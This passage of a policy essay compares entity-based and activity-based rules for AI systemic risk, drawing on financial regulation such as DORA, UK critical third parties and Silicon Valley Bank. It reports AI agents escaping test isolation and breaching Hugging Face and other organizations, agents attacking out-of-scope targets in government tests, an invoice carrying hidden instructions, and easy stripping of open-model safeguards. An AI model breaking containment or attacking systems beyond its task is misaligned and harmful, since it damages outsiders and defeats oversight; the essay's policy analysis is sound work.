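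A minimum in pounds works better for payments than for hacking or leaked data, where the possible damage is hard to estimate. Whether the rule applies should also depend on what an agent can reach in practice rather than what its deployer intended, since an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company. No wording will settle every case, but a rule with clear minimums for payments and access to live systems could cover many of the riskiest deployments without covering everyone who uses a chatbot.

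### Can a deployer answer for a model it did not build?

The most serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also raised, is that deployers do not know enough. Before a bank uses an agent, one company may train the model, another adapt it for finance and a third connect it to payment systems. Each may keep what it knows confidential. Some risks may be unknown to all of them, because those risks appear only when the parts work together. Reed and colleagues accept that the deployer should remain primarily responsible, but conclude that rules aimed only at deployers are unlikely to work.

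They would divide the duties according to what each company knows and controls. Suppose a bank's agent reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions and sends £2m to a criminal. If the developer knew from its tests that the model sometimes obeys such instructions but told nobody, the developer should bear much of the loss. If it warned the bank, and the bank still let the agent pay any sum to anyone, the bank should bear the loss. If another company had removed a filter while adapting the model, that company should share the blame.

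The case is harder when everyone acted reasonably and the fault came from the combination. The law still has to assign the loss to someone, and there is good reason to start with the bank, because the criminal's invoice was a risk of the bank's own business and the bank could have limited the payment without knowing anything about the model. Whether the bank can then recover part of the money from its suppliers should depend on its contracts with them, or on a law that overrides those contracts.

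Regulators can help deployers get the information they need. The FCA requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow inspections. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A large bank could probably get similar terms from an AI developer, although developers may resist promising anything about behaviour they cannot predict. For firms that cannot get enough information, the FSB's June draft advised testing the system more, using it only for low-risk work or supervising it more closely. If the risk is still too high, a firm may decide not to use the system.

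That advice suits banks, which have specialists and lawyers. A person who sets up an agent to manage their savings has neither and cannot negotiate with the company that sold it. To protect such people, lawmakers would have to put more of the duty on the seller, for example by requiring it to ship agents with low payment limits that the buyer must deliberately raise.

Britain can also regulate the suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess its own resilience every year, test how it would cope with disruption and take part in incident-response exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI providers to become candidates, though foreign governments may object to Britain regulating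 their companies.

This power adds designation to a system built around activities. Like the backup systems that Mendonca and Baily want AI providers to have, it would limit the harm from an outage. But it would do little about an agent that makes a bad payment while running normally, which the deployer would still have to deal with.

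## Does the danger lie in the developer or in the use?

In AI, people use the word "systemic" for at least three different dangers. Many firms may depend on one provider that fails or goes offline. Many firms may run the same model and make the same mistake at once. Or one AI system may cause damage that spreads through its own actions, for example by breaking into a company's computers and using them to reach others.

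The two questions in Borio and colleagues' test show that a rule can work well in one of these situations and be useless in another.

| Situation | Can it go wrong while the firms stay healthy? | Can a regulator make it safe without examining the whole firm? | Rule the test favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms depend on one provider | Yes in an outage, no in a bankruptcy | No, because the cause lies inside the provider | Entity-based |
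| Many firms run the same model | Yes | Partly, because each firm can limit its own losses | Activity-based |
| One system does the damage itself | Yes | Yes if the system simply had too much access, no if the developer's internal controls were weak | Depends on the cause |

### When many firms depend on one provider

A provider with sound finances can still have an outage that its customers cannot repair, and regulating the customers only helps up to a point. Suppose 100 banks use an AI service from one company, and a rule requires each bank to have a backup. They all sign backup contracts with the same second company, which has room for only 20 more banks. Every bank passes inspection, but when the first company goes offline, 80 banks lose the service. A regulator could have foreseen this only by examining the second company's capacity.

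The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial regulators do that. Financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets collected these registers. They then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could reply before the final decision on designation. From the registers, the authorities could see which firms relied on which suppliers, whereas FSOC had mostly seen totals of what MetLife owed.

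ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg.

Britain's procedure is similar. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that regulators normally recommend a supplier, which then usually has three months to respond. The Treasury expects to decide within about three months after that. It must consider how heavily essential activities rely on the supplier's services, and the number and type of firms that use them. Parliament does not debate or approve the decision.

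The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed, as reported in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* and in Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (17 November 2026). BlackRock's statement referred to Aladdin, the investment software it sells to other financial institutions. Britain has therefore named a large fund manager for supplying technology to other firms, whereas FSOC's concern about such managers had been the money they managed.

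Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though that may soon change. In December 2026 the official who directs DORA oversight told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet its criteria, but he gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January for the designation of critical AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the July decisions but said the government might need to name specific AI firms later.

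Google is on both lists and also trains frontier models, but its designation gives British financial regulators little say over those models, because the regulators oversee only the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector. If a bank used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, regulators could ask Microsoft to keep the service running, but they would have no similar power over OpenAI.

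The British Treasury designates companies "at the entity rather than the service level", but oversight covers only particular services, whereas an FSOC designation leads to supervision of everything a firm does. The difference matters for AI because the largest developers also sell advertising, software and cloud storage.

It is too early to judge whether these lists make outages rarer or shorter. A Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November. Regulators in the EU and Britain had already designated both companies, but the British oversight was only months old. Supplier lists can also address only part of the problem, because third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

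The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) states that financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. This is sensible because a bank can keep a manual procedure ready even if it has no control over the provider.

### What if the provider goes bankrupt?

A provider usually recovers from an outage within a day or two, but it may never recover from a financial collapse. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the AI-related financial exposure of the largest data-centre companies had passed $4 trillion, as Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported. The companies rely on debt and off-balance-sheet commitments, which could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. DORA's oversight covers technology risk management and the British regime covers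 operational resilience, but neither aims to limit how much a provider borrows.

New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, an advocacy paper, proposes a regime for this case. A new US council of five agency heads would designate "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". It would consider a company's size, its involvement in the financial system, whether essential sectors depended on its services, and whether customers could find alternatives. These criteria resemble size, interconnectedness and substitutability, three of the categories FSOC set out in 2012.

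If a designated company were about to fail, a new federal corporation would take control and keep its services running. A failed AI laboratory would become a non-profit research institute, and a failed cloud company would become a public utility that rented out computing power. Shareholders would lose everything. The corporation could also stop a failing laboratory from deleting its models or selling them to a foreign buyer.

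The best part of the proposal is that companies would have to prepare by planning for the conversion, keeping detailed technical documentation and depositing their code with a third party. A hospital that relies on an AI service needs it to keep working and has little reason to care who owns it. Mendonca and Baily's proposal for backup systems also aims to keep services running, but without a change of ownership.

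The finances are less convincing. New Consensus says that the industry would pay, through premiums and a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, but it is hard to see how taxpayers could be sure of paying nothing. If the failed laboratory was losing $10bn a year, removing its shareholders would not reduce that loss, so the new institute would have to raise prices, cut research or find the money elsewhere. If an AI crash had caused the failure, the other companies paying into the fund would be short of money too. The government would also take on the failed company's senior debt.

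The regime would also do little about a profitable company whose model causes harm. Companies with the most dangerous models or the worst safety records would pay higher premiums, but the regime's main powers would apply only when a company was failing or likely to fail.

### When many firms run the same model

Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers provided the AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a financial firm. This figure shows that firms rely heavily on suppliers, but not how many firms use the same model. Fifty banks would be much less likely to make the same mistake if each used a different supplier than if they all used the same one.

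Borio and colleagues' test supports an activity-based rule because a bank can be well run and still use a model with a hidden fault. The rule might limit what the model can approve and require staff to check samples of its decisions. But the test covers only firms and activities, and the fault is in the model. A model-based duty on the developer addresses the fault better, while the activity-based rule limits the damage until someone finds it.

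Regulators could also encourage firms to use different models. Suppose 100 insurers use one model to assess flood claims, and it has a 2% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If half of them switch to another model with the same chance, a fault in one model would affect 50 insurers instead of 100. But the chance that some insurers will be affected rises to almost 4%, because either model could fail. The average number affected each year stays at two. Using different models therefore makes a system-wide failure less likely, but each insurer still faces a 2% risk.

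That calculation assumes the two models fail independently. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists reasons they might not. Different developers may train on overlapping data, use the same cloud provider, rely on the same tests and software tools, or hire each other's staff. If these links are strong, two models could share a fault, and the insurers would have less protection than their contracts suggest. A regulator would need to know which model each service uses and how the models are related. The EU's registers of contracts would be a good starting point.

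### When a system does the damage itself

Several AI systems broke into computers, or tried to, during tests in 2026. These cases are the best public evidence about harm from an AI system's own actions.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes an attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July to agents in a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and they were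 not working for a customer.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 (released in June) and a model Anthropic used internally. In one case, Mythos 5's code ran on 15 outside systems.

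Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found related behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of test runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These figures show a difference between two models facing a similar test, but not how often the released product would behave this way, because the evaluators had switched off OpenAI's protective filters.

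| Incident | Setting | Developer-based rule | Model-based rule | Activity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI test, with no customer involved | Applies if it covers internal testing | Applies if it covers models before release | Applies if it considers what the agents could actually reach |
| Anthropic breaches | Tests of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Applies if it covers internal testing | Less certain for the internal model | Applies if it considers what the models could actually reach |
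| AISI simulation | Government test before release | OpenAI would have to act on the result | Applies, since this is what a test before release is for | Does not apply to the simulation, which threatened nobody outside it |

The laws in force in July were patchier than these possible rules. Illinois's duty to plan for risks from internal use does not begin until 2028. The EU's AI Act did apply to the Hugging Face case in some form, since OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act is weaker on a model like Anthropic's internal one because, according to Mehta, tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

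Under Borio and colleagues' test, the Hugging Face breach could support either regulating the activity or supervising the company. OpenAI was in no financial trouble, and a start-up or university that ran the same test with the same weak isolation would have created the same danger. That favours a rule for anyone who tests agents' hacking ability. But to judge whether the isolation would hold, an inspector would have to examine OpenAI's security, staff and monitoring, which favours supervising the company. A sensible law would set the same isolation standard for everyone who runs such tests and require more frequent inspections of the largest developers, because they run the most capable models.

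The AISI result gives some support to regulating models. The evaluators tested two models in similar conditions, and the newer one attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often. A deployer who replaced the older model with the newer one and changed nothing else could take on much more risk.

### Why developers dominate the record

All three cases involved tests of models from two large developers, but this doesn't show that developers cause most of the harm. Laboratories get the newest models first, deliberately give them dangerous tasks, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and keep detailed records. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own test four days later. If a small business's agent had carried out the attack, the business might never have found out.

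Other deployers also have less reason to look for such incidents or report them. A company may treat an agent's mistake as an ordinary software fault, or quietly compensate the customer. AI developers face close attention from journalists, regulators and outside evaluators, who mostly study the leading models.

Suppose developers cause 50 serious incidents in a year and report 80% of them, while all other deployers cause 1,000 and report 1%. The public record would contain 40 incidents from developers and 10 from other deployers. A reader would think developers caused four-fifths of the incidents, when they caused about 5%.

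So far, deployers may also have had fewer chances to do this kind of harm. The survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. But Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents do not represent the whole sector, and firms in other industries may give their agents more freedom.

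The developers' cases still show that a system can harm outsiders before its developer sells it, and without any malicious user. A law that applied only from release, or only to customers, would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Because of the bias in reporting, nobody can use these cases to estimate how much of the harm such a law would fail to cover.

### Two layers borrowed from bank regulation

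In July 2026, Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, proposed a system of tests inside laboratories to spot risk that builds up at several of them at once. It would begin as a voluntary pilot and cover only the AI systems that laboratories use internally, since those are often the most capable and the least regulated.

In the first layer, a laboratory's staff, an outside researcher or a government evaluator who found a problem would report it on a standard form to a government clearinghouse. Reports would cover dangerous abilities, signs that a system was escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's behaviour. The clearinghouse would judge how serious each report was and pass it to a group of specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group's members would be independent of the laboratory concerned and would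 have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting a system off from a network.

The clearinghouse could also compare reports, though only of breaches that someone has noticed. If the same kind of attack worked at two laboratories within a set period, the clearinghouse would treat this as a warning about the whole industry. That might have helped in 2026 if Anthropic had noticed and reported the breaches in its tests at the time. Some of those tests took place in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, and a warning could have led OpenAI to check its own isolation.

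The second layer decides how strict the controls on each system should be. Mehta would measure the damage a system could do with a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. The formula combines a property of the model with two properties of its use. The paper's example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, and its reach is 0.15 because about 400 researchers use it and its code feeds into other systems. Its score is 3.15 × 10²⁵.

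The laboratory in the example has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the likely range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. The feature is clever because a laboratory could earn lighter controls by revealing more. In the MetLife case, by contrast, FSOC had to make the argument itself, and uncertainty helped the company.

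Two other measures can tighten the controls. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the system misbehave, with less credit for testers who work for the laboratory or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, below an illustrative minimum of 1,000. The laboratory could make up the shortfall with 412 more hours from a government evaluator with full access, about 1,030 from one with limited access, or about 1,370 from its own staff. The weighting therefore favours independent testing but doesn't guarantee it.

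The other measure, a score between 0 and 1, shows how consistently a system behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so it would lose its ability to change other software until an independent audit, and the laboratory could not give it more users or tools.

Mehta takes six ideas from Basel III, the international rules for banks written after the 2008 crisis:

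- Riskier systems need more testing and auditing, as riskier loans need more capital.
- A tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" faces stricter rules, as the largest global banks do.
- Controls tighten when AI abilities are advancing quickly, as banks' capital requirements can rise during a credit boom.
- Laboratories publish standard information about safety.
- They prepare plans for shutting down dangerous models, much as banks plan for their own failure.
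- The regulator employs technical experts who can check the laboratories' claims.

Hours of testing are least like bank capital in their role as a buffer, because capital absorbs losses after something has gone wrong, while testing absorbs none of the harm once an agent has escaped. Mehta accepts that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in a crisis, no market prices that continually reveal a laboratory's risk, and no balance sheet for an auditor to check. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers could create false confidence and would calibrate the measures in trials, though the paper reports no experiments.

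The Hugging Face breach exposes a problem with the score. An isolated system has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero however capable it is. Mehta would set a small minimum value for the reach of very capable models and recalculate the score whenever their reach changed. But to keep a fully autonomous agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the strictest tier, the minimum would have to be about 0.17, which is higher than the reach of the research agent with 400 users. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, so the regulator would not have known that their reach had changed until after the attack. Thorough testing requirements might still have led to stricter controls, because they apply separately from the score.

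The scale is also relative, which weakens it as a warning about the whole industry. If every laboratory doubled its agents' reach in the same year, the industry would be more dangerous, but the scores would not rise because each agent's reach compared with the leader's would be unchanged. Mehta would also track results on ability tests, which might reveal the change, but fixed definitions of autonomy and reach would be more reliable.

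Relaxing the controls in calm periods is also a doubtful idea. Lowering a bank's capital requirement in a recession lets it use the spare capital to keep lending, but existing AI models remain just as dangerous when progress slows. Mehta defends the idea partly on political grounds, arguing that rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

### What evidence would settle the question?

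The AISI comparison changed the model while keeping the test similar. To separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's, researchers would also have to vary how much access each model has. They could give two models the same ordinary tasks at different levels of access and record how often each one took a harmful action outside its instructions.

| | Strict access limits | Loose access limits |
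|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 6% |
| Newer model | 1% | 30% |

If the results looked like these invented ones, a careful deployer could control even the newer model, and a rule on access would prevent most of the harm. But if the newer model still took harmful actions in 25% of runs under strict limits, careful deployers could not protect themselves, and the law would have to focus on the developer or the model. The result would probably vary with the task, since a payment agent is easier to confine than one that writes and runs software.

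Experiments cannot show how often harm happens outside them, so regulators also need reports from deployers. The Financial Conduct Authority has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are particularly useful because near-misses are more common than disasters and show which safeguard worked. To compare deployers with developers, regulators would need to know how many agents each group ran and for how long, because ten incidents among 100 agents would be far more worrying than 40 among a million.

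Each report should identify the model, what the agent could reach, who noticed the problem, and whether the developer or the deployer could have prevented it more cheaply. Regulators could then see whether failures cluster around certain models or certain kinds of deployment. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules will produce such records only for the financial firms it regulates, so similar damage caused by an agent working for a hospital or a supermarket may go unrecorded.

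## Does a rule push risk to whoever it leaves out?

Any rule that covers only some firms invites the complaint that it just moves risk to the rest. Supporters of activity-based rules say that designation drives business to undesignated rivals. Supporters of designation reply that firms escape activity-based rules by changing the activity or the kind of company that carries it out. American banking provides evidence on both claims. It also shows that trouble can start at a firm the rule never covered, even when no business has shifted there.

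### Loans to indebted companies

In March 2013 the three federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that already have heavy debts, often to pay for a takeover. The guidance warned banks about loans that left a company owing more than six times its annual earnings. It described an activity, but the regulators supervised only banks, so a private fund could make the same loan without their oversight.

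Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, studied how lenders responded to the guidance on leveraged lending. Banks cut back only after regulators issued clarifications in 2014, and the cuts came mainly from the large banks under the closest supervision. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. The study did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but it did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans.

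Suppose a fund lends $100m to an indebted company, using $40m from its investors and $60m borrowed from a bank. If the loan loses $30m, the fund's investors bear all of it. If it loses $70m, the investors lose their $40m and the bank loses $30m. The bank is safer than if it had made the whole loan itself, so the guidance may have done some good. But a regulator who counted only the bank's own leveraged loans would think its exposure had fallen from $100m to nothing.

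Defenders of designation can fairly cite this as an activity-based rule that borrowers avoided by switching lenders. But borrowers could switch because the rule bound only some lenders. No US regulator had power over both banks and private funds, which is the gap Kress and colleagues complain about. A rule that applied to every lender would have given borrowers much less reason to switch.

### Why mortgages moved to nonbanks

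Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that nonbank lenders' share of American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Online lenders grew especially fast. To find out whether regulation was responsible, they looked at four burdens that had grown heavier for banks: capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a new supervisor after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed.

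These burdens affected some places more than others, depending on which banks lent there. Buchak and colleagues could compare changes in heavily affected markets with changes elsewhere, an approach called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a fall in interest rates, should cancel out. Banks retreated where the burdens were heavier, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

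Buchak and colleagues also modeled the mortgage market and attributed roughly 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so the comparison between markets is stronger evidence. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, or about $420 to $480 a year on a $300,000 loan. Their customers were apparently paying for a better service, so cheaper loans from less regulated companies cannot fully explain the growth.

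Capital requirements are entity-based rules, so the mortgage shift shows that activity can also move out of reach of rules on firms. The requirements applied to banks because they were banks, and the same activity continued at companies that were not banks.

*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the $10 trillion mortgage market, found that nonbanks replaced banks in loans that lenders can easily sell, but could not do so in loans that the lender has to keep and fund itself. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy most ordinary mortgages, and their standards apply whoever made the loan. A government that wanted the same rule for every lender could therefore set it through these buyers.

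### Silicon Valley Bank and the size line

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. After the 2008 crisis, Congress had required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50bn in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250bn but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to groups with at least $100bn. The Federal Reserve then sorted large banks into four categories and put Silicon Valley Bank's parent in the one with the lightest requirements.

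The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its 2023 review of the failure, records that the bank grew from $71bn to more than $211bn in assets between 2019 and 2021. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn on 9 March 2023, and managers expected them to demand another $100bn the next day. Regulators closed the bank before that could happen. Two days later the government promised to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared that the trouble would spread. The bank was systemically important even though it was well below the $250bn line.

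The Federal Reserve also found that under the older rules, the bank would have faced its first official stress test in 2020 instead of 2024 and would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio. That ratio requires a bank to own enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

| | Bank's ratio under the full rule | Required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99% | 100% |
| September 2022 | 73% | 100% |
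| December 2022 | 91% | 100% |
| February 2023 | 83% | 100% |

The bank would have needed about $14bn more in such assets in February 2023. That is a tenth of the $140bn that depositors withdrew or were about to demand, so the rule could not have stopped the run once it began. The rule might have helped earlier, by making the bank publish its ratio every quarter and change how it invested. The Federal Reserve concluded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

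The size line was only one cause of the omission. Under the older system, the full liquidity rule applied to banks with $250bn in assets or $10bn in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank had crossed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. A weaker version of the rule was due to apply to the bank in late 2023, but the Federal Reserve estimated that the bank would have met it by only two or three percentage points. The Federal Reserve also conceded that if the old thresholds had stayed in place, the bank might have limited its size and foreign business to stay below them.

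A new independent review disputes part of this account. Bowman announced its first results in September 2026 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), the review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their slowness partly to a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and rejected the claim that the 2018 changes had caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history" and had already questioned the reviewer's links to the official who oversaw the looser rules. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment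 of three earlier government reviews.

The two reviews disagree about why supervisors were slow. Even if the new review is right, the bank still escaped rules that would have applied without anyone having to be certain. In March 2022, when supervisors should have acted, the bank was already just short of the full liquidity requirement. Supervisors' hesitation is a reason to have more rules that apply automatically.

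The bank's failure is poor evidence that a rule pushes risk elsewhere, because neither review found that customers chose the bank to escape the stricter standards. It does strongly suggest that a size threshold can miss a dangerous firm, particularly a fast-growing one, because the duties apply only after the firm has grown. The Federal Reserve's long transition periods added to this delay. AI companies can grow faster than any bank, and a law based on last year's revenue would have the same delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to count planned spending is a sensible response.

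### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, are the obvious gap in a rule on named American AI developers. Chinese companies make many of the best open models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability.

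Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are similar or somewhat longer. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the stronger model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, and it warns against extending either result to abilities other than hacking.

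The real gap may be wider. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in hacking. *Open models* may also do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the standard tests use simple set-ups without the software tools developers train their models to use. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

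Even if the general gap is twice Epoch AI's estimate of four months, it is only eight months. A rule that makes named American companies guard against misuse therefore delays an attacker by less than a year on most of these estimates. The delay is still valuable if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems, but they may have to be quick. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

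Lawmakers who drop the list of companies and use a compute threshold do not solve this problem. Epoch AI's estimates show why.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
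| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations classes the obsolete GPT-4 as dangerous but not the two much stronger open models. All four models fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI gives no estimate for some newer open models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which may have used more operations.

This does not show that American rules pushed the danger to China, because Chinese companies were publishing strong models before any state's frontier law took effect. Like Silicon Valley Bank, they are firms that the rule leaves out, and that gap would exist even if no customers had moved. There is still good reason to regulate the leading American developers, since the most dangerous abilities appear in their models first. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match the sharp improvement in hacking that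 two closed models showed in April 2026.

The US government seems to have accepted the gap for now. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

### Foreign developers, modified models and affiliates

A state can regulate a foreign developer that sells access to its model there, because the developer could lose customers and income. It has much less power over one that publishes the weights. An activity-based rule doesn't reach that developer either, but it reaches the people who use the model. A bank in Illinois that ran its agents on GLM-5.2 would have the same duties as one that used an American model.

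Modified models are harder to regulate. AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes an open model refuse dangerous requests. Suppose someone uses 10²¹ operations to do this to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴. The total rises by only 0.02%, so no compute threshold would detect the change, and the person who made it has almost no revenue. A rule on running agents would apply if that person ran the model as an agent, but not if they only published the altered copy. Lawmakers would need a separate rule against publishing models with their safeguards removed.

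Affiliates are the easiest of these problems. A developer that divided its revenue between two companies would gain nothing under the FRONTIER Act or California's law, which both add affiliates' revenue together. But it could also split the training. One affiliate might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model, and another might add 6 × 10²⁵ of reasoning training. Each stays below 10²⁶, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The law can prevent this by counting all the computation used to develop a model, whoever performed it.

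Combining affiliates' revenue doesn't help when the companies are independent. Suppose a large retailer pays a start-up $400m to train a frontier model and takes an exclusive licence to it. The retailer did not train the model, and the start-up's revenue is too low for the state laws to treat it as large, so only the lightest duties would apply to a model used by a giant company. A rule on running agents would still cover the retailer.

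| Who might escape | Rule on named large developers | Rule on running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer that publishes weights | Reaches it poorly | Reaches people who run the model, where the law applies |
| Person who removes an open model's safeguards | Does not apply | Applies only if they run it as an agent |
| Developer that splits its revenue among affiliates | Applies if the law adds them up | Applies to any affiliate that runs agents |
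| Company that pays an independent start-up for a model | Does not apply | Applies |
| Small business with one agent | Does not apply | Applies |
| Anonymous attacker | Does not apply | Applies on paper |

The activity-based rule has the wider reach in nearly every row. But the table shows only who would be breaking the law, and an inspector may never find some of the people in the last two rows.

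### Can anyone enforce a rule against small or anonymous deployers?

Small businesses are easy to identify, but breaking the rules may be cheaper for them than following them. Suppose the rules on agents cost a shop $3,000 a year to follow, and the fine for ignoring them is $50,000. If inspectors catch 1% of offenders each year, the expected fine is $500, and a shop that cared only about money would ignore the rules. Inspectors would have to catch more than 6% before following the rules became cheaper, and no agency is likely to visit that many shops.

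The mortgage market suggests that it is better to apply a rule at a step no one can skip. A nonbank can make a loan without a bank regulator's approval, but it still needs someone to buy the loan. Similarly, an agent that pays bills needs a bank account, so the law could require banks, and the companies that sell agents, to enforce spending limits. Inspecting a few hundred banks and software suppliers is much easier than inspecting a million shops.

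Cloud companies could serve the same purpose for anyone who rents computers to run a large open model, but only for a while. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. After that, a deployer can run the agent at home, where no cloud company can see it.

An anonymous attacker doesn't need any of these businesses to cooperate. AISI points out that people can run copies of an open model on private systems, where their use can't be monitored. Hacking is already a crime, so a rule on agents would only give prosecutors another charge against a hacker they had already caught. A government could prevent this use only by acting before the developer publishes the weights, and American and European governments have no such authority over Chinese developers. They can still prepare defences,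 with the few months' warning that closed models provide.

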